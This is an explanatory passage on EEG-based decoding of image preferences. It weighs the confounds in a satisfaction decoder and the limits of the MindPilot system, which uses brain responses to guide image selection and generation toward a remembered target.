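The decoder could also have inferred the verdict from how long people took to answer, if they were slower to reject pictures than to accept them. When someone presses 0.5 seconds after the three-second viewing period, the EEG used runs from 1.2 to 3.2 seconds after the picture appeared. When someone takes 1.5 seconds, it runs from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds, so more of it comes from after the viewing period.

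The decoder could also have detected how the pictures looked rather than whether people liked them. Electrodes near visual areas were among the more informative ones, and unsatisfying pictures may have looked different, with garbled lettering or too many objects. Testing the decoder on pictures that some people liked and others did not would help settle this, because a decoder that relied on the picture alone could not predict each person's verdict.

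*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the brain's response to the picture. Ten people memorised a target image and then looked at a series of others. The program scored each image by how closely the EEG response resembled a target response, and used the scores to choose or generate the next images. Over ten rounds, people rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The scores correlated with the ratings, but that analysis left out four of the ten people because of poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for excluding them.

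A graded score can guide a search better than a yes or no. But this score measures how closely an image resembles the target, and a person may not like a close match. When Li and colleagues separately tested whether the system could make people feel more positive, they used the participants' ratings as feedback instead of EEG.

They also point out that different images can produce similar EEG responses. A high score may therefore come from the right object, a similar shape or a similar background. Neither *MindPilot* nor the satisfaction decoder identifies which part of the picture produced the score.
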